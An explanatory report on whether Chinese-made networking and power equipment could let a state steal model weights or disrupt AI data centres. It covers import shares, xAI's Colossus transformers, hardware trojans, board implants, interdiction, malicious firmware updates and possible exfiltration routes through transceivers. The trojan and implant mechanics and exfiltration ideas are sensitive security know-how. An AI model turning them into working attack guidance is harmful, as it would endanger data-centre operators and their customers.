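# Security risks from foreign-made networking and power equipment in AI data centres

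## Which equipment is in question, and what is at stake?

An AI data centre contains specialised processors, the networks that connect them and the electrical equipment that powers them. Most of the security debate has been about the processors, but China makes much of the other equipment, including the optical transceivers that send data over glass fibre, the transformers that lower grid voltage to a usable level, and the batteries that take over when the grid fails. Officials in the United States and elsewhere worry that a hostile state could use this equipment to copy data held in the data centre or to shut it down.

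Reuters reported in August 2026 that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was drafting a ban on new models of Chinese transceivers, as Quinn recounts in the newsletter ChinaTalk. President Trump has also declared an emergency over the security of the power system. His order lets the Department of Energy block or attach conditions to certain purchases for the grid and for data centres, according to *Ameryka chce wygrać wyścig o AI*, a report in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita. Whether such measures make sense depends on which devices could do harm, which in turn depends on where each device sits and what is inside it.

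### The path of the data

Data starts at an AI chip, which shares a server with several other chips. The servers are stacked in a cabinet called a rack. Copper wire carries data over short distances within the rack. To go further, data passes through a network card, which puts it into packets, to a switch, which reads each packet's destination and forwards it. An optical transceiver, a module about as long as a finger, plugs into the front of the switch and turns the electrical signal into light. A fibre carries the light to another row of racks, where a matching transceiver turns it back into an electrical signal. Traffic leaving the data centre passes through further layers of switches to a router at the edge of the site, which sends it out over long-distance fibre.

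Operators prefer copper where they can use it because, according to Quinn, an optical transceiver at modern speeds draws roughly a hundred times the power of a one-metre copper cable. But fast signals degrade over distance in copper, so links between racks use fibre, and a large cluster needs a very large number of transceivers. *Optical component revenue reaches nearly 25b in 2025* (2026), a note from the market research firm Cignal AI, put expected 2025 shipments of the faster types (400 gigabits per second and up) at 42 million.

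An AI data centre usually runs at least three networks. The back-end network connects the AI chips, which use it during training to exchange intermediate results and parts of the model. It normally has no direct route to the internet. The front-end network connects the servers to storage and to users, and carries training data, customers' questions and the answers. The management network carries much less traffic. Staff use it to restart machines, monitor temperatures and install updates. It reaches the baseboard management controller (BMC) on each server board, a small computer that can control the server even when the server is off. An intruder on the management network would find few secrets in its traffic, but might be able to change the software on everything attached to it. Operators often give the power and cooling plant a separate monitoring network, which may or may not connect to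 the others.

### The path of the power

Electricity typically arrives from the grid at tens or hundreds of thousands of volts, and a substation transformer steps it down. Switchgear, meaning the breakers and the relays that trip them, splits the supply among the parts of the building and cuts off any circuit that develops a fault. Smaller transformers near the computer halls lower the voltage again. The current then passes through the uninterruptible power supply (UPS), a set of batteries and electronics that carries the load while backup generators start. Power distribution units take the current to the racks, where power supplies convert it to the low-voltage direct current that chips run on.

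Inverters appear at several points along this path because batteries and solar panels supply direct current, which must be converted to the alternating current that most of the building uses. A conventional UPS contains one inverter, the container-sized battery stores that operators now put beside the building contain more, and any solar farm that feeds the site has many. Battery stores are becoming more common. *America's AI Boom Has a Trade Policy Blind Spot*, published by the Coalition for Prosperous America, which campaigns for domestic manufacturing, explains that a data centre can get its grid connection sooner if it agrees to draw less power at peak hours, and that batteries also suit the rapidly changing load of AI work.

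The data centre owns only some of this equipment. RAND's *Supply Chain, Energy, and AI Nexus* (2026) divides power projects for AI into front-of-the-meter, behind-the-meter and off-grid. An operator chooses the equipment on its own side of the meter but usually has little say over what the utility buys for the other side.

### What there is to hack

A large transformer is essentially an iron core with copper windings in a tank of oil. It runs no code, so nobody can hack it, though a manufacturer could deliberately build it badly. An attacker would instead need to hack the electronics attached to it, such as the monitor that measures oil temperature or the controller that adjusts the voltage. Similarly, an attacker could hack the circuit board that manages a battery cell, but not the cell itself. The table describes a typical model of each device; models vary, especially in whether they have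 a radio.

| Equipment | Processor | Updatable firmware (built-in software) | Radio or outside connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network card | Yes | Yes | Data network; no radio |
| Switch | Yes, a full computer beside the forwarding chip | Yes, plus an operating system | Data and management networks; no radio |
| Optical transceiver | Yes, a small one | Usually, through the switch | None of its own |
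| Fibre, plain copper cable | No (a copper cable may hold a memory chip that identifies it) | No | No |
| BMC | Yes | Yes | Management network |
| Transformer | Only in attached monitors and controllers | Only in those attachments | Sometimes a modem for remote monitoring |
| Switchgear | In digital relays and meters, not in a plain breaker | Yes, in the relays | Often a control network |
| UPS | Yes | Yes | Often a network card for monitoring |
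| Batteries | In the management system, not in the cells | Yes, in the management system | Large stores often link to a service firm |
| Inverter | Yes | Yes | Often, by cable, Wi-Fi or mobile network |

The transceiver and the inverter are at opposite ends of this range. A transceiver has a processor, some memory and firmware, but Quinn quotes Cignal AI as saying it has no "external management connection", so an outsider would have to go through the equipment it plugs into. The maker of a large inverter often expects to connect to it remotely for maintenance. Quinn notes that the FCC restricted foreign-made inverters in July 2026, but the transceiver ban that Reuters reported in August was a draft that officials might still change or shelve.

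### What an attacker would want

The most discussed target of theft is the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies them has the model without paying to train it. A thief might also want the training data, the data that customers send in (which for some operators includes government work), or the research code that contains a laboratory's methods. The weights of a large model fill hundreds of gigabytes or more, while a valuable piece of research code may fit in a few megabytes, so a leak too slow to extract the weights could still be enough to steal the code.

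An attacker might instead want to cause an outage, which does not require reading any data. Training links thousands of chips so tightly that a fault in one part can hold up the rest. Supply shortages can also cause delays, and according to Counterpoint Research's *Innolight, Coherent, Lumentum* (2026), a missing batch of transceivers can leave a billion dollars' worth of AI chips idle.

That last case involves no hacking, since China could simply stop selling. *Power Surge* (2025), a chapter from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, describes Chinese officials demanding sensitive data from foreign firms that applied for mineral export licences, and warns of similar pressure through energy equipment. A cut-off of new supplies is a separate danger from an attack through installed equipment, and it could still harm a site that has no Chinese electronics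 but had counted on Chinese spares. People confuse the two dangers because a ban on Chinese products addresses both. Two vendors who spoke to the trade outlet Fierce Network for *Proposed U.S. ban on Chinese optical transceivers threatens AI data center boom* guessed that the government's real aim with transceivers was to remove a chokepoint, since stealing data through them is not easy.

### Vulnerability, backdoor, implant, hardware trojan

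Suppose a UPS contains a card that lets staff watch it over the management network, and an outsider finds a way to log in and cut the power. There are several ways this could have come about:

- A programmer forgot to check what users type into the password field. The card has a **vulnerability**, an unintended flaw that an attacker can use.
- The maker wrote in a second, secret password. That is a **backdoor**, a hidden means of access that somebody put there on purpose.
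- Someone opened the crate on its way to the customer and soldered on a small radio. The radio is an **implant**, a component or piece of code that an attacker adds to a finished design.
- Someone altered the circuit of the card's processor before the chip factory produced it, so that a rare sequence of signals unlocks it. That is a **hardware trojan**, a malicious change to the circuit of a chip.

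The terms overlap, since an implant or a trojan may serve as a backdoor. A backdoor and a vulnerability can also consist of exactly the same code. They then differ only in the programmer's intention, which taking the device apart will not reveal. Much reporting uses "backdoor" for any of the four.

### What "foreign-made" means

A "Chinese" device may be one designed in China, assembled in China, or sold by a Chinese-controlled company, wherever that company's factories are. For transceivers, these definitions lead to very different classifications. The world's largest transceiver vendor, Innolight, is Chinese. Counterpoint Research reports that Innolight and its Chinese rival Eoptolink buy their signal-processing chips from the American firms Broadcom and Marvell, and lasers and other optical chips from Lumentum, Coherent and Japan's Mitsubishi Electric. Final assembly and testing for American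 customers often take place in Southeast Asia, where both companies have expanded production in Thailand.

Batteries can be the reverse case, with a Chinese design but an American factory and owner. The Coalition for a Prosperous America notes that Ford is converting a plant in Kentucky to make cells with technology licensed from China's CATL, the world's leading battery company.

These differences matter for security because whoever designs a device usually writes its firmware, and whoever assembles it has the chance to add a part. A government that can give orders to the company that owns the product line may be able to demand a malicious update years after delivery, even for units assembled in Thailand. Import statistics use the country of origin that the importer declares, which may not be where the designer, assembler or owner is based.

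The FCC has used more than one meaning of "foreign-made". The Legal 500's *Covered List Roundup* (2026) describes restrictions on named firms, on components from those firms, and on whole categories of "foreign-produced" goods, whoever makes them. It is still undecided which meaning would apply to transceivers. One vendor told Fierce Network that a ban that covered lasers would be far more disruptive than one on finished modules, because most lasers "come through China". That is hard to reconcile with Counterpoint's list of American and Japanese suppliers, unless the vendor meant lasers that Chinese module makers import and then re-export.

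### How much comes from China

The most useful estimates for transceivers come from two research firms, Counterpoint Research and TrendForce. The trade site I-Connect007 reports TrendForce's figures. For power equipment, the Coalition for a Prosperous America uses US customs data, and Digital Watch's *Power hardware shortages are delaying AI data centre expansion, despite record investment* summarises Bloomberg figures.

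| Equipment | Chinese share | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical transceivers | Nearly two-thirds | Units supplied worldwide by Chinese companies | Counterpoint Research |
| Optical transceivers | About 60% | World revenue from data-centre modules | Counterpoint Research |
| Optical transceivers | About 56% | World contract manufacturing capacity, 2026 | I-Connect007 |
| Lithium-ion batteries | 59% | US imports by value, 2025 | Coalition for a Prosperous America |
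| Transformers | 10% | US imports by value, 2025, broad customs heading | Coalition for a Prosperous America |
| Switchgear | 6% | US imports by value, 2025 | Coalition for a Prosperous America |
| Some transformers and switchgear | Near 30% | US imports, selected categories | Digital Watch |

The transceiver estimates agree well, given that they measure different things. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reports in *From optical modules to chips* (2026) that another research firm, LightCounting, gives Chinese companies seven of the top ten places and over 60% of the market. All of these figures are for the world market. For American data centres, Foundation for American Innovation's *China's Hidden Point of Leverage* (2026) claims that Innolight and Eoptolink supply most of the high-speed modules. That is plausible, because Counterpoint estimates that more than 90% of the leading Chinese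 makers' revenue from the fastest modules comes from abroad, mainly from the big American cloud companies.

The transformer figures, 10% and nearly 30%, cover different ranges of equipment. The lower one is for customs heading 8504, which also includes all kinds of power converters, such as UPS units and inverters, so it is a poor guide to the large transformers at a substation. The higher one, which Rzeczpospolita attributes to Yury Dvorkin of Johns Hopkins University, covers only selected categories. Measured in units, US imports of Chinese high-power transformers rose from fewer than 1,500 in 2022 to more than 8,000 in the first ten months of 2025, according to data from the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie reported by Digital Watch.

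Some Chinese goods may also reach the United States through other countries. Between 2020 and 2025, China's transformer exports to Vietnam grew by $1.5 billion a year and US imports of transformers from Vietnam grew by about $1.4 billion. The Coalition for a Prosperous America, which has a stake in tougher tariffs, interprets this as a sign of rerouting, but the trade totals cannot show that the same goods passed through Vietnam. Using similar evidence, the group finds no such sign for Mexico, the largest source of US switchgear, because Mexico shipped about ninety times as much switchgear to the United States as it bought from China.

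The 59% import share for batteries (down from a peak of 71% in 2023) covers lithium-ion batteries for every use, including cars. The Coalition for a Prosperous America also reports that older lead-acid batteries still meet roughly 90% of US demand for UPS systems. Dependence on China is therefore heaviest in the big battery stores outside the building, and the import share is a much weaker guide to dependence in the battery room next to the servers. The online book The Machine Behind AI lists no Chinese company among the five leading suppliers of UPS units in North America, though Huawei is in the top five worldwide.

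American factories could not quickly fill a gap in the supply of transformers. RMI, an energy research organisation, estimates domestic production at only 20% of US demand for large power transformers in 2025 and about half of demand for smaller distribution transformers. Most imported grid equipment comes from Mexico, Southeast Asia and Europe.

### The transformers at Colossus

Elon Musk's xAI ran into that shortage when it built Colossus, its AI data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. Before 2020, buyers waited 24 to 30 months for high-power transformers; they now wait up to five years, and Musk has named transformers as a bottleneck. xAI bought some from Hyosung HICO, a South Korean firm with production in the United States. Customs records cited in Oligarch Watch's *Musk's AI supercomputer, used by U.S. military, secretly relies on Chinese hardware* show that it also bought some from China.

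From October 2024, an xAI affiliate, CTC Property LLC, imported at least eight shipments of three-phase, oil-filled transformers from China, totalling 2,218 metric tons in 1,069 packages. Some units had capacities above 10,000 kilovolt-amps and others between 650 and 10,000. These ranges match brackets in the customs tariff, so the exact capacity of any single unit cannot be determined from them. The packages average about two metric tons, far too little for a complete transformer of the larger class, so many probably held radiators, fittings and other parts.

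The Daily Beast's *Musk’s AI fortress hides a secret that Trump will hate* adds that the transformers came from Shanghai. Shanghai is a major port, so the units may only have been shipped from there, and later accounts that call them "Shanghai-made" could be wrong. Neither outlet names a manufacturer, and it is not known who designed the units or whether a Chinese or a foreign-owned company built them.

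Oligarch Watch says the transformers could leave Colossus open to espionage or sabotage, and points out that xAI had won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. xAI did not answer Oligarch Watch's request for comment. The danger would depend on whether the units came with electronic monitors or voltage controllers, who wrote the firmware, and whether xAI connected these attachments to any network. A plain oil-filled transformer without them could not be hacked. The customs details that Oligarch Watch published cover the units' weight, type and capacity, but not their attachments.

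## How could equipment be compromised before or after delivery?

Several companies help produce the electronic monitor on a transformer like those at Colossus. One designs its main chip, another fabricates the chip, a third solders it to a circuit board, and the firm whose name is on the case usually writes the firmware. A freight company delivers the finished unit and a contractor installs it. The maker may then send software updates for years. Someone could tamper with the monitor at any of these stages. In *Supply-Chain Security and Trust*, the security writer Schneier (2019) estimates that thousands of people, each acting alone, could add a backdoor to a product.

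The stages differ in how many people an attacker must recruit and how many devices the attack reaches. Intelligence agencies do not publish the costs of such operations, so the cost column is only a rough ranking.

| Stage | Who has to cooperate | Devices affected | Cost | Discovery and denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | An engineer at the design firm or one of its suppliers | Every chip of that model | High | Hard to find; may pass for a design error |
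| Chip fabrication | Possibly one person with access to the layout files | Every chip made from the altered files | High | Very hard to find; hard to explain away |
| Board assembly | Factory staff, and often the people who test the boards | Usually a whole batch | Cheap parts, costly access | An extra chip is visible and has no innocent explanation |
| Firmware | A programmer at the maker, or nobody if a vulnerability already exists | Every unit with that version | Low to moderate | Experts can find it; easy to call a mistake |
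| Shipping | Someone at the carrier or in customs | A few | Moderate for each unit | Hard to find; many possible culprits |
| Installation and maintenance | One technician or tenant | A few | Low | Cameras and logs may identify the person |
| Updates and remote service | A few of the maker's staff, or a thief with their access | Every connected unit, or a chosen few | Low | The file is evidence; the maker can blame a bug or a thief |

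### Inside the chip

A chip starts as a written description of what it should do. Software turns the description into a network of logic gates, which each perform one simple operation, and then into a layout, a map of every transistor and wire. The design firm often buys ready-made blocks from other companies and may hire a contractor to draw the layout. A dishonest engineer at any of these firms could add a few gates. If the gates were added early enough, the finished chip would match its design files, so comparing the two would not reveal them.

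*Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2014) describes an early hardware trojan. King and colleagues had altered a processor's design so that anyone who sent it a particular network packet gained complete control of the machine. Other researchers have since automated the insertion of trojans. In *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs*, Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband (2025) wrote software that finds rarely active parts of a large design and adds harmless, trojan-like circuits there to test detectors. The machine-learning detectors they tried missed these circuits. *An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans* (2026) describes a way to hide trojans inside standard cells, the ready-made gate layouts from which designers assemble a chip. The trojans took up a smaller share of area and power in larger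 chips.

Most design firms then send the layout to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies, because few can afford their own. *A2* (Yang, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) cites a forecast that a production line for the smallest transistors would cost $20 billion by 2020. A foundry employee who wanted to insert a trojan would have only the layout, without the names of the parts, and could not enlarge the chip or move the existing parts.

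In 2013, Becker and colleagues presented a way to compromise a chip without adding any parts. Manufacturers mix traces of other elements, called dopants, into silicon so that transistors can switch. There are two types, and using the wrong one in parts of a logic gate can fix its output permanently at 1 or 0, while the wires and transistors still look normal.

The team tried this on a design derived from the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. Computers use random numbers to make encryption keys, so someone who can guess the numbers may be able to read encrypted data. The generator computes each number *r* as

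*r* = AES(*K*, *c*)

where AES is a standard encryption method, *K* is a secret 128-bit key and *c* is a 128-bit internal value that changes each time. The trojan fixes all of *K* and all but *n* bits of *c*. An attacker who knows the fixed values then has to try only 2ⁿ possibilities instead of 2¹²⁸. For *n* = 32, that is about 4.3 billion, few enough for an ordinary computer to go through.

The output still looked random, because AES turns even slightly different inputs into completely different outputs. With *n* = 32, it passed a standard set of randomness tests from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The generator tests itself whenever it powers up by comparing a 32-bit checksum with a stored value, but an attacker can search in advance for fixed values that give the right checksum. Becker and colleagues evaluated all of this in simulation.

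A gate that is always stuck has a weakness, according to Yang and colleagues: ordinary testing is more likely to catch it than a trojan that stays dormant. Their own trojan, A2, waits for a signal from the attacker. It needs as little as one extra gate, which fits into a gap in the layout. Inside is a capacitor, a component that stores charge, connected to a wire that seldom changes value in normal use. Each time the wire switches on, the capacitor's voltage rises by

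Δ*V* = *C*₁ × (*V* − *V*₀) / (*C*₁ + *C*₂)

where *C*₂ is the capacitance of the main capacitor, *V*₀ is its present voltage, *C*₁ is the capacitance of a smaller capacitor that tops it up, and *V* is the supply voltage. Charge leaks away all the time, so occasional changes have no lasting effect. But a program that makes the wire switch rapidly can push the voltage past a threshold. The trojan then gives that program the privileges of the operating system.

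Yang and colleagues had a 65-nanometre processor made with the A2 trojan inside it. The trojan took up less than 0.08% of the chip. A comparable trojan in ordinary digital logic would have needed 91 cells. A2 worked in all ten chips they tested, at six temperatures from −25 to 100 °C. At the fastest rate they measured, one version of the trigger needed about seven changes in the wire's signal. A varied set of ordinary programs did not set the trojan off.

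The team had laid out the processor, so it knew which wire to tap. A foundry employee would have to work that out from the map, which is harder but probably possible, since the team found the privilege setting in an unlabelled version of the design. The attacker also has to run a program on the finished chip. Any customer of a cloud company can do that on a rented server, but the small controller in an optical transceiver normally runs only its maker's firmware. Quinn reports that the FCC fears a transceiver controller could contain an altered circuit that turns malicious after a rare event, such as a sudden rise in temperature. Neither team tried its trojan in a transceiver.

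Tampering at a foundry may not require management's involvement. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, point out that one person with access to the layout files could swap one standard cell for another, and the normal production process would then manufacture the altered chip. They studied electron-microscope images of chips from four technology generations, from 90 down to 28 nanometres. In every generation, they found pairs of cells that looked nearly or completely identical but had different functions, often exact opposites. The problem was worst at 28 nanometres. They used such pairs to build a backdoor into a small open-source processor core.

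Dorschel and colleagues did not study whether electrical tests would detect one look-alike cell being swapped for another. More expensive imaging might tell the cells apart, and designers could avoid using them with little penalty. But this kind of microscope inspection destroys the chip, so a buyer can check only a sample. According to *T-TER* (2019), which proposes a defence against the A2 trojan, inspecting every chip thoroughly enough to rule out the most advanced trojans is infeasible.

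### On the circuit board

In 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek alleged that Chinese agents had added tiny chips to server boards from the American company Supermicro. Supermicro and the supposed victims denied it. The dispute led engineers to ask whether such an implant could work. Bloomberg's illustration placed it between the baseboard management controller (BMC) and the memory that holds its firmware. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Making sense of the Supermicro motherboard attack* called this "just the right place to compromise the BMC".

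*Modchips of the State*, a talk at the hacker conference 35C3, describes a prototype the speaker built for that position. It altered the firmware on its way from the memory to the BMC, so that the BMC ran a few extra instructions as it started. The contents of the memory stayed the same, so someone who read them out would find nothing wrong. The prototype worked about half the time in an emulator but only about one time in 80 on real hardware, and it was larger than the component it was meant to replace. The speaker thought better engineering could solve both problems.

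Security researcher Monta Elkins altered a Cisco firewall in his basement in 2019. *Adding a Hardware Backdoor to a Networked Computer* (Schneier, 2019) quotes a report that he used a $150 soldering tool, a $40 microscope and some $2 chips. According to Computing's *Tiny $2 spy chip can be added to IT hardware*, the chip posed as an administrator connected to the firewall's service port and created an account that an attacker could use to open remote access. Elkins said that most administrators would probably not notice the change. Hiding an implant is harder on some boards than others. Hackaday's *Building a Proof of Concept Hardware Implant* (2018) described a prototype for a network card that still needed an inconspicuous way to attach the chip.

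These demonstrations show that the parts can be cheap, but they used equipment the researchers already had on their benches. Tampering in the factory is harder. *Modchips of the State* explains that a camera compares each bare board with its design, so extra holes or copper tracks would show up. A component buried between the layers could also affect the electrical test results, and the attacker would then have to tamper with the tests as well.

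Swapping one part for a look-alike during final assembly is easier. One company told the speaker that a factory would certainly install cheap substitutes unless the customer had someone there to watch. The usual motive is to save money, but a counterfeit chip with the right markings can contain a completely different circuit.

### In the firmware

A programmer can write a backdoor into a device's firmware without adding any parts, and the factory then copies it into every unit. If someone finds the backdoor, the maker can claim it was a mistake. Outside experts can sometimes find a backdoor by reverse-engineering the firmware, but they have to repeat the work for each new version.

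An outsider may not need the programmer's help. *Lights Out*, a presentation from the hacker conference DEF CON 34, describes ways to get past the login on BMCs and then gain more control over the server. It lists results for products from HPE, Dell, Supermicro and Nvidia. All four companies are American, so avoiding Chinese brands would not prevent such attacks.

### Between the factory and the rack

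An intelligence agency can intercept equipment in transit, add an implant and send it on without the maker knowing. This is called interdiction, and documents leaked by Edward Snowden describe the US National Security Agency doing it to Cisco equipment. The talk *Modchips of the State* says agencies like this method because the change is easy to conceal, reaches only the intended target and is very hard to trace to whoever made it. According to the talk, tampering in the factory offers only the first of these advantages.

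The agency has to know what the target has ordered and when it will ship. It also has to open, alter and reseal each unit by hand, which is practical for a router but not for a delivery of 10,000 transceivers.

Someone can also tamper with equipment after it arrives. *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (Shah and Feldman, 2026) warns about colocation, in which several companies rent racks in the same building. According to the paper, colocation accounts for more than 90% of public data centres and about a fifth of the world's computing capacity. An American AI company may therefore have a Chinese company's servers in the next rack, and landlords rarely advertise who the other tenants are. Short-term contractors often do routine maintenance. A tenant or technician who visits regularly could plant a listening device or replace a part with an altered one.

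If an unauthorised person can open the rack, a switch designed and built in the United States is just as exposed to tampering as a foreign-made one, so a ban on Chinese parts would not reduce this risk.

Physical access can be enough to steal a model. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) describes the Hermes attack, published in 2021, in which researchers with physical access to a graphics processor recorded the unencrypted traffic between it and the rest of the computer. They reconstructed whole neural networks from that traffic. The largest models now run across many chips, so a thief might have to tap many links or find one that carries all the weights.

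Shah and Feldman cite no case in which a tenant or contractor has tampered with a neighbour's equipment. They think someone with regular access could get around door cards, cameras and logs, but that person would still risk arrest, unlike a programmer in another country. An AI company can remove the danger from neighbours by occupying a whole building, but it will still need to let contractors in.

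### Through the maker's own updates

The maker's update channel may be the easiest way to compromise equipment. Operators want updates because they fix vulnerabilities. A well-designed device checks that each update carries the maker's digital signature, but a malicious update from the maker would pass this check.

Equipment that passes every inspection on delivery can still be compromised later through a malicious software update. A government can wait for years, until it knows which data centres matter and has a reason to act, before ordering the maker to send one out. Only the few employees who control the keys used to sign updates have to cooperate, and an attacker who breaks into the maker's systems may not need their help. According to Schneier, the attackers behind NotPetya, a destructive computer worm, spread it through a fraudulent update to a popular Ukrainian accounting program.

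Parton (2025), in *Written testimony to the Select Committee*, gives the example of cellular modules, which connect vehicles and other machines to the mobile network. *The Risks of Chinese-Produced Cellular Modules* (2026), a memo from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, calls these modules the backbone of the networks that link devices such as drones and security cameras. A module's maker can update its firmware over the air, and Parton says it is impossible to inspect every update for malware. A battery store or inverter that contains a module may therefore accept new code from both its own maker and the module's maker.

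Remote service access can let a maker disable equipment without sending it an update. If a maker can log in to an inverter to repair it, the maker may also be able to switch it off with an ordinary command.

How easily a device could be compromised after delivery depends largely on how it is connected. A battery storage system with its own modem might receive a file without the operator's knowledge. A transceiver normally gets new firmware only through the switch, when the operator's staff choose to install it, and they can test it on a few units first.

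A malicious update also leaves evidence. Anyone who keeps a copy of the file can study it, and the signature points to the maker, who would have to blame a thief or a programming error. A maker caught sending one could lose most of its foreign customers, so a government would probably save this method for something important.

### Many sites or one target

If an attacker alters a chip design or a factory's output, the change reaches every buyer. That suits someone who wants to shut down many sites at once, but each altered unit gives somebody another chance to notice, and a single discovery would alert every customer. If 1,000 customers each have an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of finding the change, the chance that nobody finds it is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If only five customers receive altered units, that chance is 99.5%. The true odds are unknown, and a dormant trojan might be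 much harder to find than this example assumes.

A factory that makes standard boards usually doesn't know where they will end up. *Modchips of the State* points out that some altered boards might go to a customer who finds the implant.

Sending a few altered units to one target avoids most of that risk, but the units have to end up somewhere useful to the attacker. One altered BMC could be enough to steal model weights if it is in a server that holds them, while an altered transceiver might sit in a box of spares for years. The attacker also has to start again for each new target.

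A maker could also compromise equipment after delivery through a software update. If it had sold clean equipment to thousands of sites and knew which serial numbers went where, it could send a malicious file to just one of them. Researchers who bought the same model and took it apart would find nothing wrong with it.

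## Could networking equipment be used to steal data?

Networking equipment carries nearly everything worth stealing in an AI data centre, including the weights on their way from storage to the chips. But a device that carries data cannot necessarily steal it. A compromised device, or several working together, would have to complete four steps:

1. **See the data in readable form.** Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. It blocks this step if it happens before the data reaches the device.
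2. **Select what matters.** A link that runs at 800 gigabits per second can carry 100 gigabytes every second, most of it useless to a thief.
3. **Store or re-encode it.** The device has to hold the selected data until it can send it, and perhaps disguise it as ordinary traffic.
4. **Get it out.** The data has to reach someone outside, over a network or by some other route.

Different devices could carry out different steps of the theft. For example, a switch could pick out the data and a router could send it abroad. To stop the theft, the operator only has to block one of the steps reliably.

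### Inside a transceiver

Data leaves the switch as a fast electrical signal, which blurs as it crosses the circuit board to the transceiver. A digital signal processor (DSP) in the transceiver cleans up the signal, which uses about half of the transceiver's power, according to Quinn. A laser supplies the light that carries the bits down the fibre. When light arrives from the fibre, a photodetector turns it into a faint current, an amplifier boosts the current, and the DSP recovers the bits. A microcontroller, the small processor that runs the transceiver's firmware, controls the DSP and the laser's settings and communicates with the switch.

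The module therefore has two separate paths. The traffic goes through the DSP at hundreds of gigabits per second. Management messages, such as the module's temperature and model name, go between the microcontroller and the switch over their own wires, usually at about a megabit per second or less. The microcontroller doesn't normally handle the traffic.

This makes theft harder for a module maker that controls only the microcontroller's firmware, because it would also need to use the DSP. The leading Chinese makers buy their DSPs from American firms, so they would have to substitute an altered chip or find a way to misuse the genuine one.

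### The claim and the reply

US officials want to stop Chinese companies from using transceivers to steal data, plant malware or disrupt service, according to Reuters reporting cited in Hindustan Times' *Why is the US planning to ban new Chinese data center models*. Divyansh Kaushik of the advisory firm Beacon Global Strategies told Reuters that transceivers "definitely pose a risk", but he is not quoted explaining how one could be used to steal data.

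The government's reasoning is easier to examine in the FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain*, an order adopted in July 2026. It concerns "logic-bearing" components (roughly, any part that processes data digitally) from companies on the Covered List, the FCC's list of equipment whose new models it will not authorise for import or sale. The FCC wrote that such components could let these companies "access, store, disrupt, and/or misroute U.S. communications" without the user knowing.

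The FCC took that phrase from its 2021 order against China Telecom (Americas), a telephone and internet carrier. A carrier runs the network, so it can decide where messages go and copy them on the way, while a transceiver doesn't control where they go.

The FCC is more careful elsewhere in the order, where it says the harm depends on a component's "function, privileges, and integration into the device". That is right, and it is why each device should be examined separately. The technical works it cites there deal with altered chips, phone modems and computer firmware. In comments summarised by the FCC, David Feith and Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, and Chris McGuire all list transceivers among the programmable parts that an adversary could exploit. None of the summaries describes how a transceiver would be used to steal data.

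Some supporters of a ban base their case on the risk of disruption rather than data theft. Swarztrauber warns in *The Hidden Supply-Chain Risk Inside America's AI Data Centers* that compromised firmware might degrade or disable optical links.

Quinn calls the espionage claim unfounded, arguing that large cloud companies encrypt traffic before it reaches the transceiver, so a compromised transceiver could scramble the bits but could not read them, store them or send them anywhere. An unnamed security expert whom Quinn interviewed agreed that transceivers are a poor tool for spying.

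A networking module could store almost none of the data that passes through it. At 800 gigabits per second, one megabyte of memory fills up in ten millionths of a second, so a module could never hold an AI model. It could hold an encryption key or a password, if it were able to detect one in the traffic.

Sending the data out would be hard but may be possible. An altered DSP might add a forged packet to the traffic, which the next switch would forward like any other. The packet would have no direct way out of the building on a back-end network, but it might on a link that leads to the internet. A module could also hide a slow signal in tiny changes to the laser's brightness, which an accomplice could read by tapping the fibre. Both methods are inferred from how the parts work, and no transceiver is known to have used either.

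Quinn's strongest argument is that the module handles only encrypted bits. The evidence offered is Microsoft's statement that all traffic in Azure, its cloud service, is encrypted by default "within a region or between regions". A cloud region usually contains several data centres, so the statement may refer only to the fibres between buildings. It does not establish that two AI chips in the same hall encrypt the data they send each other.

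### What AI networks encrypt

Encryption hides data only from the devices between the one that encrypts it and the one that decrypts it. If two switches encrypt the link between them, as an Ethernet standard called MACsec allows, the transceivers and fibre carry only encrypted data, but each switch decrypts the data it receives and can read all of it. If the AI chips encrypt the data instead, the switches can read only the addresses they need for forwarding. "The traffic is encrypted" can describe either arrangement, but a compromised switch could steal data only in the first.

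Three kinds of network commonly link AI chips. The best documented publicly is **InfiniBand**, a fast network technology that NVIDIA sells for AI clusters. InfiniBand has several kinds of "key", but they do not encrypt data. NVIDIA explains in its security guide that they "are not involved in cryptographic operations but rather serve as access tokens". A management key, for example, stops an unauthorised machine from reconfiguring the network.

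The partition key, a 16-bit label on each packet, separates one customer's traffic from another's. Fifteen bits identify the partition, and the remaining bit shows whether the member is "full" or "limited". Limited members can exchange packets only with full members. If the label doesn't match the receiver's list, the network card or the switch discards the packet. This prevents equipment that works as intended from delivering data to the wrong customer, but it doesn't hide the packet's contents from the switch that checks the label.

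Operators have to set up even this separation. Oracle, which rents out InfiniBand clusters, explains that every network card and switch starts in a shared default partition. It says it needed controls that InfiniBand "wasn’t built to provide out of the box" to isolate customers who have full control of their servers. NVIDIA tells operators to create a partition for each customer and to restrict what ordinary machines can do in the default one.

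NVIDIA's newer advice also focuses on isolation. Its list of good practices includes separate management keys for each port, regular key changes and a fixed map of which device belongs where. In June 2026 the company introduced ready-made security profiles that set up much of this automatically. NVIDIA's summary of the profiles lists partitions, protection for management messages, access control by device identity and continuous checking, but not encryption of the data itself.

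One InfiniBand feature, NVIDIA's SHARP, requires the switch to read the data passing through it. During training, each chip calculates its own corrections to the model, and the chips then need the sum of all the corrections. SHARP saves time by having the switch do some of the adding. Ordinary encryption from chip to chip would prevent this, because the switch could not read the numbers it has to add.

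InfiniBand traffic is probably unencrypted by default. An operator's software could encrypt the data before sending it, but that would take time, and AI clusters are designed to move data between chips' memory with as little processing as possible.

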